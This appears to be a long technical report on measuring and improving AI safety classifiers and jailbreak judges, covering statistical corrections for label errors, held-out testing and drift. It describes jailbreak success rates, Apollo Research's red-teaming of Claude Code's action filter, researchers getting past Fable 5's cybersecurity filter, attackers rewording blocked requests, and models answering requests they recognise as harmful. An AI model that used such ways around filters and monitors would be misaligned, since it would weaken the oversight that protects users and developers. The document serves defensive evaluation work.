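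*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how FAR.AI checked a model's labels against people's. FAR.AI tests how easily jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get a model to answer harmful requests) defeat the safeguards of leading models. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response for how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An attack counted as successful only if the response met the threshold on all three scores, a strict rule that should produce few false positives and many misses. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses. Measured against their final labels, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

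The judge's miss rate ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If the judge misses a third of successes whatever the technique, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the threshold. This might partly explain why a random search of 1,000 jailbreaks found no universal one for biology on any of the four main models, although it found some for every other subject on two of them.

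The judge's 23.6% miss rate also depends on how the team chose the responses. For the two models that attacks often defeated, the team picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had labelled successes and failures. Of the 194 labelled successes, 188 were correct, but 58 of the 206 labelled failures were successful attacks. If the judge labelled only 10% of all attempts successes and these shares stayed the same, correcting for verification bias would give a miss rate of about 72%.

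A judge's error rates also apply only to the exact prompt used to measure them. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu had language models choose between two lettered answers, one meaning "flag" and the other "do not flag". In 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, swapping the letters turned a judge that mostly flagged too much into one that mostly missed harm, or the reverse. Rewording the instruction did this in only one combination. A developer who edits the judge's prompt therefore has to check the judge against human labels again.

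### Recall against another classifier

Developers often save effort by scoring one classifier against another instead of against human labels. Anthropic published figures of this kind in October 2026 for a method called self-assessment. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate.

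The 78% is the method's true recall only if the stronger classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and no harmless ones. Self-assessment catches 78% of the 800, or 624. It might catch all of the other 200 or none of them, so its true recall is between 62% and 82%. If the two classifiers tend to miss the same conversations, the true figure is near the bottom of that range, but the test doesn't measure whether they do.

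The 78% could also be too low. If the stronger classifier flags a harmless conversation and self-assessment doesn't, the test counts that as a miss by self-assessment. The higher figure for high-priority conversations fits this explanation, since serious cases are probably less ambiguous, but self-assessment may also just be better at detecting obvious harm. The 1% is uncertain too, because some of the supposed false positives may be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify.

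A filter may share more of its mistakes with the model that trained it. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview wrote the assessments that Claude learned from, and that further training rewarded Claude for priority scores close to its teacher's. If a similar model also supplies the reference labels, the test partly measures how closely Claude has copied its teacher. The article also reports that recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false-positive rate. Larger models presumably understand harm better, but they may also reproduce the teacher's mistakes more closely. When Anthropic left fraud out of the training examples, recall on fraud stayed above 80%, which suggests that the method does more than copy.

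O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, warns that self-assessment relies on the main model to recognise a deceptive prompt that has already worked on it, whereas a separate filter is isolated from that prompt. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that models often respond to requests they correctly identify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and over 50% for Mistral Large. This partly answers the concern, because a model that has just given a harmful answer may still label the conversation correctly.

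凤凰网 reports that in a test where self-assessment blocked conversations in real time, it reduced determined attackers' success rate by only about a third, from 79% to 54%, because the attackers could see what triggered it and try again. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment for monitoring, where users don't see the verdicts.

### How wrong labels distort a filter's score

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a perfect filter flags exactly those 100. A judge model labels all 100 correctly but also labels 1% of the 9,900 harmless outputs as harmful. These 99 wrong labels make the test set appear to contain 199 harmful outputs. The filter flagged only 100 of them, so its measured recall is about 50%.

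A perfect filter's measured recall always equals the judge's precision, so it depends heavily on prevalence. With the same judge:

| Prevalence | Measured recall of a perfect filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Wrong labels can also make a bad filter look good. A filter that makes exactly the same mistakes as this judge wrongly flags 99 harmless outputs, yet its measured recall and precision are both 100%. A developer who relied on these scores would choose it over the perfect filter. Real filters and judges share only some of their mistakes, so the measured recall can be too high or too low.

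A judge's misses distort the results much less in this example. If the judge labels 5 of the 100 harmful outputs harmless and makes no other mistakes, the perfect filter's measured precision falls to 95% and its recall stays at 100%.

The simplest correction is to have people check every output the judge labels harmful. In the example, they would read 199 outputs instead of 10,000 and remove all 99 wrong labels. But they wouldn't find the harmful outputs the judge missed, and at a prevalence of 0.01% they would have to read about 100 wrongly labelled outputs for each harmful one.

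### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct the totals without finding the individual mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this correction in 1978, for use in medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity (also called recall) and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless.

The apparent prevalence is the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful. It is the judge's equivalent of a flag rate, and the same equation applies:

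apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and labels 194 of 10,000 outputs harmful. The true prevalence is then (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0094 ÷ 0.94, or 1.0%.

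To correct a filter's recall, the developer applies the formula separately to the flagged and unflagged outputs. With the perfect filter, this judge labels 95 of the 100 flagged outputs harmful, and the formula corrects this 95% to 100%. The judge labels 99 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs harmful, and the formula corrects this 1% to 0%. All 100 harmful outputs were therefore flagged, so the corrected recall is 100%.

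This works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, and they often aren't. Suppose the filter misses 10 of the 100 harmful outputs because they use an unusual cipher, and the judge can't read the cipher either, so it labels all 10 harmless. It also wrongly labels about 1% of the unflagged outputs harmful, which the formula again corrects to zero. The corrected recall is then 100%, although the true recall is 90%.

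The correction is also very sensitive to the specificity. A developer might estimate it by running the judge on 500 outputs that people have labelled harmless. If the judge gets 5 wrong, the estimated specificity is 99%, with an interval from 97.7% to 99.6%. If the specificity is 99.6%, an apparent prevalence of 1.94% is corrected to about 1.6%. If it is 97.7%, the corrected prevalence is negative, because such a judge would label 2.3% of outputs harmful even if none were. With only 500 labels, the developer therefore cannot tell whether harmful outputs make up 1.6% of the sample or almost none of it.

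### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random sample from the same source, and the judge labels the small sample as well. Then:

estimated prevalence = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human label − judge label) on the small one

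Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the judge labels 1.94% of 100,000 outputs harmful. In a sample of 2,000 of these outputs, people label 20 harmful and the judge labels 39. The human label minus the judge's label averages −19 ÷ 2,000, or −0.95 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful outputs is 1.94% − 0.95%, or 0.99%.

The margin of error depends mostly on how many of the 2,000 items people and the judge label differently. If the judge caught 19 of the 20 harmful outputs and wrongly labelled 20 harmless ones, people and the judge differ on 21 items, and the margin is about ±0.46 percentage points. The 2,000 human labels without the judge would have given ±0.44, so the 100,000 extra labels made the estimate slightly less precise. If the judge had wrongly labelled only 2 harmless outputs, the margin would have been ±0.18. Later versions of the method give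 the judge's labels less weight when they are less useful.

To correct recall, a developer can estimate the numbers of caught and missed harmful outputs in this way, and divide the first by the sum of the two. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, the method works even if the judge is less accurate on some kinds of output than on others, as long as the human sample is random. If the judge can't read a cipher, for example, the outputs it mislabels appear in the human sample in proportion to how common they are, though the sample may contain none if they are very rare. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over to the estimate.

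### A test for staying below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a failure rate is below a limit, such as the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. People label a small set, which provides estimates of the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate e. The developer then calculates how often the judge would report a failure if the true rate were exactly at the limit α:

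α′ = e + (s − e)α

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula in reverse. The judge then labels a large set of N outputs. To pass, the share that it calls failures must be below α′ by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both sets:

margin = 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/N + α²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²e(1 − e)/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the human-labelled set. With 1.645 in the formula, the chance of passing a system whose true rate is at or above the limit should be at most 5%. Feng and colleagues prove that their method controls this risk even though the judge's error rates are only estimates.

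One of Feng and colleagues' comparisons uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the judge has s = 90% and e = 10%, α′ is 30% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the judge must report failures in less than 25% of outputs, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate below 18.8%. A developer who knew the judge's error rates exactly could pass a system at 24.1%, while one who used only the 100 human labels would need about 17.9%. The judge helps only a little here because uncertainty about its error rates removes most of its potential benefit. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between every practical method they tested and what exact knowledge of the error rates would allow.

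The judge has to be much better when the limit is low, as it is for safety filters. For a limit of 1% and a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the formula implies that the test would need about six times as many human labels as using people alone, however many outputs the judge labels. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the test would need about a sixth as many human labels as using people alone.

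Small human-labelled sets cause trouble here too. If 1% of outputs are failures, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the developer can't estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge makes no false positives on the set, the last term under the square root is zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about the judge's false-positive rate. Feng and colleagues also accept that prediction-powered inference often makes better use of the same labels, but their method shows which of the judge's error rates is the problem, which helps in choosing a better judge.

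### Combining several imperfect raters

All of these corrections assume that some labels are right. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for cases where every rater makes mistakes and nobody knows the truth. It works in a loop:

1. Guess each item's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate the prevalence and each rater's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
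4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

The method gives accurate raters more influence. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful. Rater A catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, while B and C each catch 80% and wrongly flag 5%. Once the method has estimated these rates, it gives the following results:

| Who flags the output | Majority vote | Probability that it is harmful |
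|---|---|---|
| A only | harmless | 30% |
| B and C only | harmful | 11% |
| A and B only | harmful | 97% |

An output that only A flags is almost three times as likely to be harmful as one that only B and C flag, but a majority vote would label the first harmless and the second harmful.

The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, the same assumption that causes trouble in capture-recapture. Three raters can vote on an item in eight ways, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The method must estimate seven unknowns (the prevalence, plus two error rates per rater), which leaves no data to test the assumption.

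Judge models probably don't err independently. To check the labels in his benchmark, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, about half of them harmful. The models agreed with each other (kappa 0.92) more than with the benchmark's labels (0.89 and 0.87). These figures imply that the three sets of labels differed on about 12 items, and that both models disagreed with the benchmark on about six of those. If the benchmark's labels were right and the models erred independently, we would expect both models to be wrong on the same item less than once in the 150.

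When two models agree with each other but not with a benchmark, either several of the benchmark's labels are wrong or the models share mistakes, and agreement figures can't show which. The Dawid-Skene method would tend to favour the models' labels and give the models higher accuracy estimates because they agree. Adding a third model with similar training would strengthen this effect. A developer can limit the problem by including human raters and checking the results on some items that experts have labelled carefully.

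### Rechecking disagreements

When a classifier disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong, so developers often recheck the disagreements before they publish error rates. Timm and colleagues rechecked the disagreements on 84 of their 600 responses. The reviewers saw only the request and the response, not the classifier's verdict or the original label.

| | Before review | Changed by reviewers | After review |
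|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's apparent misses | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 16 | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Judge's apparent false positives | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 2 | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

The denominators change because relabelled responses move from one group to the other. The review corrected some real mistakes, including all five supposedly successful attacks on GPT-5.5. But a review like this can only improve the classifier's score, because changing a disputed label turns an error into a correct verdict. The reviewers did not recheck responses where the judge and the original rater made the same mistake, because the two had agreed.

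Two people labelled 120 of the responses, and their kappa of 0.80 allows a rough estimate of how many wrong labels the review missed. It implies that they disagreed on about 10% of the responses. If all of those disagreements were independent slips, each person mislabelled about 5%, which would mean about 30 wrong labels among the original 600. The review found 18, which leaves about 12 among the 516 responses that nobody rechecked, where the judge had agreed with the label. If those 12 were spread evenly across the 516, the judge's miss rate would be about 26% and its false-positive rate 3.4%, higher than before the review. The true number of remaining wrong labels could be lower, since some of the disagreement between the two people may have been about what counts as harmful.

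The developer should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that reviewers can't tell which are which. If reviewers reread 100 of the 516 agreements and change 3 labels, about 15 of the 516 labels are probably wrong. The interval is wide, from 5 to 44, but without the sample the developer would be assuming that none were wrong. The developer should sample separately from the items that both the judge and the rater called harmful and those that both called harmless, because errors in the first group add false positives and errors in the second add misses.

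### Sending uncertain items to people

People's time is limited, so it makes sense to give them the items on which the judge is least certain. Hu tested how well this works for six general-purpose models on seven public datasets, measuring certainty by the probability that each model assigned to its answer. On average, the models were wrong on 26% of all items and on 15% of the half they were most certain about. If people labelled the other half without mistakes, the overall error rate would be about 7.5%, compared with 13% if they labelled a random half.

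The benefit varied a lot between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate on the remaining items fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but for OLMo-2-7B it fell only from about 32% to 25%. OLMo's confidence didn't separate its mistakes from its correct answers very well. These are small open models, and the best current judges probably make fewer mistakes. A developer would still need to test whether a judge's uncertainty predicts its errors.

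The models were far too confident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. A standard fix, temperature scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on labelled data, and converts back. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best constant was 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. Scaling brought the models' stated confidence much closer to their accuracy, but it couldn't change which items they were least sure about, so people would still receive the same items.

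Checking only low-confidence labels leaves confident mistakes in the reference labels, including disguised requests that the judge confidently labels harmless. People therefore need to check some confident labels too, and the developer has to weight each result by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose a judge labels 1,100 of 100,000 outputs harmful, and 1,000 of its 100,000 labels are low-confidence. People read half of the outputs with low-confidence labels and 1 in 100 of the other 99,000. In the first group, they find 150 outputs wrongly labelled harmful, each of which represents two. In the second, they find two harmful outputs that the judge missed, each of which represents 100. The corrected estimate is 1,100 − 300 + 200, or 1,000 harmful outputs.

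Without the confident items, the estimate would have been 800. The two misses are weak evidence of the exact number, since the interval for the confident items runs from about 55 to 730 harmful outputs. Reading more of the uncertain items wouldn't narrow that interval.

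## Correcting the filter and measuring it again

Once a developer trusts its labels, it can use them to improve the filter. Staff collect errors, sort them by cause, revise the rules or the training data, and retrain the filter. They then test it on examples not used in the revision, release it and monitor it. They repeat this process because users, models and policies keep changing.

### Sorting errors by cause

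| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | the filter followed the policy, but the policy's authors don't want that result | rewrite the rule and relabel the items it affects |
| Label | a second look changes the reference label | correct the label and leave the filter alone |
| Missing information | a person who saw only what the filter sees would also get it wrong | show the filter more |
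| Model | the rule and label are right, but the score is far on the wrong side of the threshold | add training examples or use a larger model |
| Threshold | the score is just on the wrong side | move the threshold and accept more errors of the other kind |

A developer who skips this step and retrains on every apparent error will teach the filter the mistakes in the labels. It also makes sense to adjust the threshold last, because retraining changes the scores. A threshold of 0.7 might flag twice as much traffic after retraining as before.

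Errors in a filter's rules can look like errors in its model. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short account of tests on Claude Code's action filter, lists four questions that the makers of such filters must settle: when the filter should step in, what counts as a user's authorisation, where information may go, and how much the filter should see. The first three are about rules. For example, a filter could stop a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent tries to run it. More training examples won't help until the filter's makers choose between these options.

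### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Most of the false positives therefore came from the rules about what to block.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the filter. On August 7, 2026, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Questions about symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5.

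The 85% reduction applies only to biology. At launch, Anthropic said that all of Fable 5's filters together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If biology accounted for half of those sessions and that half fell by 85%, the total would drop from just under 5% to just under 3%.

The figure also combines Anthropic's products, which can hide large differences between them. If a chat app produced 90% of the fallbacks and a coding tool the other 10%, a 90% drop in the app and a 40% drop in the tool would give the same 85%. The count also has to treat refusals consistently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flag that caused a fallback in Anthropic's apps caused a refusal through the API, unless the customer had turned on fallbacks.

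A bigger limitation is that fallbacks measure the flag rate, which mixes false positives with harmful requests that the filter caught. Suppose the launch version flagged 100,000 biology exchanges, 100 of them harmful. These invented outcomes would both count as an 85% improvement:

| | Launch version | Retrained, good outcome | Retrained, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 100,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
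| False positives | 99,900 | 14,901 | 14,960 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 100 | 99 | 40 |

False positives fall by about 85% in both cases, so Anthropic's figure is good evidence that the filter now blocks harmless text far less often. It is almost no evidence of how often the filter misses harmful text. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

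Anthropic could measure how misses changed by running both versions on the same traffic and reviewing a sample of the exchanges on which they disagree. Exchanges that both versions flag or both allow don't affect the difference in misses. In the example, if the new version flags nothing that the old one allowed, they disagree on 85,000 exchanges. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of these would find about seven harmful ones in the bad outcome and probably none in the good one. They would learn how many misses the revision had added without knowing how many the launch version already had.

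The log contains Opus 5's answers to the flagged requests, so the developer would have to run those requests through Fable 5 privately before anyone could judge what the new filter would let through. Reviewers would also need to read a sample of the 15,000 remaining fallbacks to find out how many are harmless.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* restated the result as an 85% drop in how often the updated filter fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. This claim is narrower than the one in August, and the two are hard to reconcile exactly. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were dual-use requests that the new filter still blocks, a fall from 100 to 15 means the other fallbacks fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%. The two figures match only if very few of the fallbacks were dual-use requests, or if the filter now blocks fewer dual-use requests too.

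Users' accounts can't settle the question either. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task, and an observer's joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Such stories help engineers find topics to test, but people have little reason to post about questions the filter allowed.

### Why collected errors can't measure the error rate

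The errors a developer gathers make good training examples but bad test items. The collection contains only exchanges that the filter got wrong, so the filter's error rate on it is 100%, whether the filter fails overall on one exchange in ten or one in a million.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the cycle using this kind of collection. They asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, retrained the classifier on those messages, and repeated the process. The successful messages contained less swearing and more figurative language than ordinary offensive ones, which showed the researchers what kinds of offensive language the classifier missed. But the original classifier's recall on the messages collected against it was necessarily zero, because it had marked all of them as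 safe.

The new version's score on old errors is misleading too, because it can improve even if the filter hasn't changed. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's filter twice on the same 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 16 in one run and 10 in the other. Anyone who had collected the 16 misses and tested the unchanged filter on them again would have seen it catch at least six, which would look like a 38% reduction in misses.

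A patch for a known failure raises the same issue. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026, Anthropic released a new version. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new version blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. A developer needs this figure to check the patch, but it covers only one technique, which Anthropic knew about when it built the new version. It does not show the filter's miss rate on other techniques.

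Active learning, in which developers label the items the filter is likely to learn most from, creates a milder form of the bias. Markov and colleagues used it for OpenAI's 2022 moderation filter. They ran the latest version on a large random sample of production traffic, then selected some items to label at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the filter was least certain. They retrained the filter on the labelled items and repeated the process, changing the mix as different categories needed work.

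A filter may be wrong on nearly half of the items it is least certain about, even if they make up only a thousandth of traffic. Its error rate on items selected for uncertainty would then be much higher than its error rate on all traffic. The items drawn at random don't have this problem, and a developer could set some of them aside for testing before training starts. The developer could also test on the items selected for uncertainty if it had recorded each item's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly, as in importance sampling.

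Old errors are still worth keeping as a regression test, which engineers run on every new version of the filter. If an error returns, a revision has undone an earlier fix.

### Held-out sets

A held-out set contains labelled examples that the people improving the filter never see. Splitting the data at random is often not enough to create one. If a company sends the same template thousands of times, copies will end up on both sides of the split, and the filter can score well by memorizing them. Developers can avoid this by putting all of a user's conversations, or all the synthetic examples generated from one seed, on the same side. Testing on traffic from a later month is a stricter check.

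A held-out set also becomes less reliable when engineers reuse it to choose between versions of a filter. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and test them all on the same 200 harmful items. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to miss only about 6%. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the best version's score still tends to be too good. The usual solution is to choose a version using one set, then test it once on another set kept for that purpose.

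In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research tested Claude Code's filter by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and its recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the filter, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on a second, held-out set that Anthropic had never had access to.

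Anthropic reports that on that held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This result is better evidence that the changes work on new attacks than the fall from 12% to 7% across both sets, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the filter to the held-out set.

The published figures don't include the held-out set's miss rate. If the old version's rate there was also 12%, it missed 120 of every 1,000 attacks and caught 880. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 and miss about 18 of the 880, for a total of about 78 misses, or 7.8%.

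Whether a change like this reduces misses depends on the filter's initial miss rate. If the change again caught half of the attacks the filter had missed but missed 2% of those it had caught, a filter with an initial miss rate below about 4% would end up missing more attacks than before. Anthropic's account of the exercise gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened filter. The extra context may have reduced false positives too, as stating the rules did in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but a filter can also catch more attacks just by blocking more overall.

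Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new filter version or when models become riskier. This seems sensible because developers can update a filter without releasing a new model, and earlier results may not apply to the new version.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

Developers often compare two versions by looking at whether their confidence intervals overlap. This wastes information if both versions judged the same items. Suppose an old and a new version each judge 400 harmful outputs from a held-out set:

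| | New version catches it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 354 | 6 | 360 |
| Old version misses it | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The miss rate fell from 10% (interval 7.4% to 13.3%) to 7% (4.9% to 9.9%). The two versions did equally well on 376 of the items, so only the other 24 can show which is better. The overlap between the separate intervals does not by itself make the improvement doubtful.

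McNemar's test uses only those 24. If the versions were equally good, each item on which they differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b for the items that only the new version gets right and c for those that only the old version gets right, the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. Here it is (18 − 6)² ÷ 24, or 6.0, so the improvement is probably real. When there are few differences, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 has a probability of about 2.3%.

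The totals alone aren't enough for this calculation. If the first version had missed 40 outputs and the second had missed 28 entirely different ones, the miss rates would still be 10% and 7%, but χ² would be 144 ÷ 68, or 2.1, which chance could easily produce. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only the two miss rates.

The test also gives no indication of the size of the improvement. For that, the developer needs an interval for the difference:

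(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

In the example, this is 3.0 percentage points, plus or minus 2.4.

Apollo's result shows why the number of items matters. With 1,000 held-out attacks and a starting miss rate of 12%, the counts would be about 60 and 18, and χ² would be about 23. With 100 attacks at the same miss rate, the counts would be about 6 and 2, and χ² would be 2.0. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the set contained.

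The developer should run the same comparison on harmless items, where b and c count the false positives that the new version removes and adds. A new version that catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones may only have an effectively lower threshold. The developer can remove this difference by setting both versions to flag the same share of harmless traffic before comparing their misses.

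### The cybersecurity filter

Anthropic published more evidence for its next revision, which was to the cybersecurity filter and came out with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The headline figure has the same weakness as the biology one. Anthropic's summary reports 60% fewer false positives, but further down the page the 60% refers to interventions per session in Claude Code, which is a flag rate. Part of the fall came from a rule change that lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filter was meant to block.

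Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports the two kinds of error separately. One test measures recall on examples from the categories that the filter is supposed to block, and Fable 5.1's filter got the maximum score. Other tests measure how often the filter blocks defensive work, such as patching known flaws, and Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5. The filter therefore became more permissive towards defenders while still catching the known harmful examples.

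The tests have weaknesses. If two versions of a filter both catch everything in a test, the test can't show which is better. For the tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic used traffic that its existing monitoring had picked out, so the sample would miss requests disguised well enough to get past that monitoring. The traffic for the defensive coding test came from users of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose requests may differ from those of Fable users, and a language model classified which sessions were purely defensive.

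Often the test changes along with the filter, and a difference between old and new scores could then come from either. Anthropic avoided this problem when it tested Fable 5.1's filters with an automated attacker. It first removed two of the attacker's tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It then ran the revised test on three earlier models as well as the new one, eight times each, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

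### Drift

A filter's error rates can change even if the filter doesn't. Users may raise new topics, as when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A new model may phrase its answers differently from those the filter was trained on. The harm an error causes can also change. At launch, flagged Fable 5 requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August the biology ones went to the newer Opus 5. As the fallback model improves, a wrong flag harms the user less, but a correct flag may also prevent less harm.

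Blocking also changes what people send next. Suppose attackers reword blocked requests and try again, making up to five attempts each, and the filter has a 10% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. About 41% of the attackers eventually succeed, although the miss rate per request stays at 10%. Each attacker sends about four requests on average, where one would have been enough without the filter. Because the filter roughly quadruples the harmful requests in the log, a developer who saw only the log might conclude that more people were attempting misuse.

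Harmless users also react, and a better filter can attract people the old one drove away. Suppose users send 2,000 biology questions a month and the filter wrongly blocks 1,800. If a correction cuts the rate of wrong blocks by 85%, the filter will block 270 of them. But if users hear about the change and start to send 10,000 such questions a month, it will block 1,350. The monthly count will then have fallen by only 25%, even though each question is 85% less likely to be blocked. Running both versions on the same stored traffic avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what people will ask once the new version is live.

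### Keeping an audit sample

To tell these changes apart, a developer can keep a fixed random sample of traffic, perhaps 100,000 exchanges, and never train on it. The developer runs every new version of the filter on this sample, so any change in the results comes from the filter or the labels. The developer also draws a fresh sample each month. If the same version flags 0.05% of the fixed sample and 0.09% of the fresh one, the traffic has probably changed.

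Labels in the fixed sample need a version number that identifies the rules behind them. Suppose that under the old rules the filter should block 100 of the 100,000 exchanges, and that new rules allow 40 of those. The old filter flags 400 exchanges and the new one flags 160:

| | Misses, old rules | False positives, old rules | Misses, new rules | False positives, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
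| Old filter | 8 of 100 | 308 | 6 of 60 | 346 |
| New filter | 42 of 100 | 102 | 6 of 60 | 106 |

If the developer scores each filter by the rules in force at the time, the miss rate seems to rise from 8% to 10%. Under the new rules, both filters have a miss rate of 10%. Under the old rules, the new filter's miss rate is 42%, mostly because it allows things that the old rules prohibited and the new rules permit. To see what the retraining did, the developer has to score both filters by the same rules, which requires relabelling the affected exchanges and keeping the old labels.

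A sample of this size measures false positives well but usually contains few harmful exchanges. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it would contain only about 10 of them, so the developer still needs a separate held-out set of known harmful cases.

The fixed sample gradually stops resembling current traffic, so the developer has to replace it from time to time and run the current filter on both the old and new samples to connect the two series of results. If engineers read the filter's errors on the sample to decide what to fix, the sample is no longer held out. Users may also delete conversations in the sample, and those users may have asked about more sensitive things than others.

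A random sample of the data Anthropic keeps would leave out some business customers, because eligible ones can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Under a system that Anthropic plans to introduce in stages from autumn 2026, these customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. To measure the filter on their traffic, Anthropic would need them to label samples under the same rules and send back the counts.
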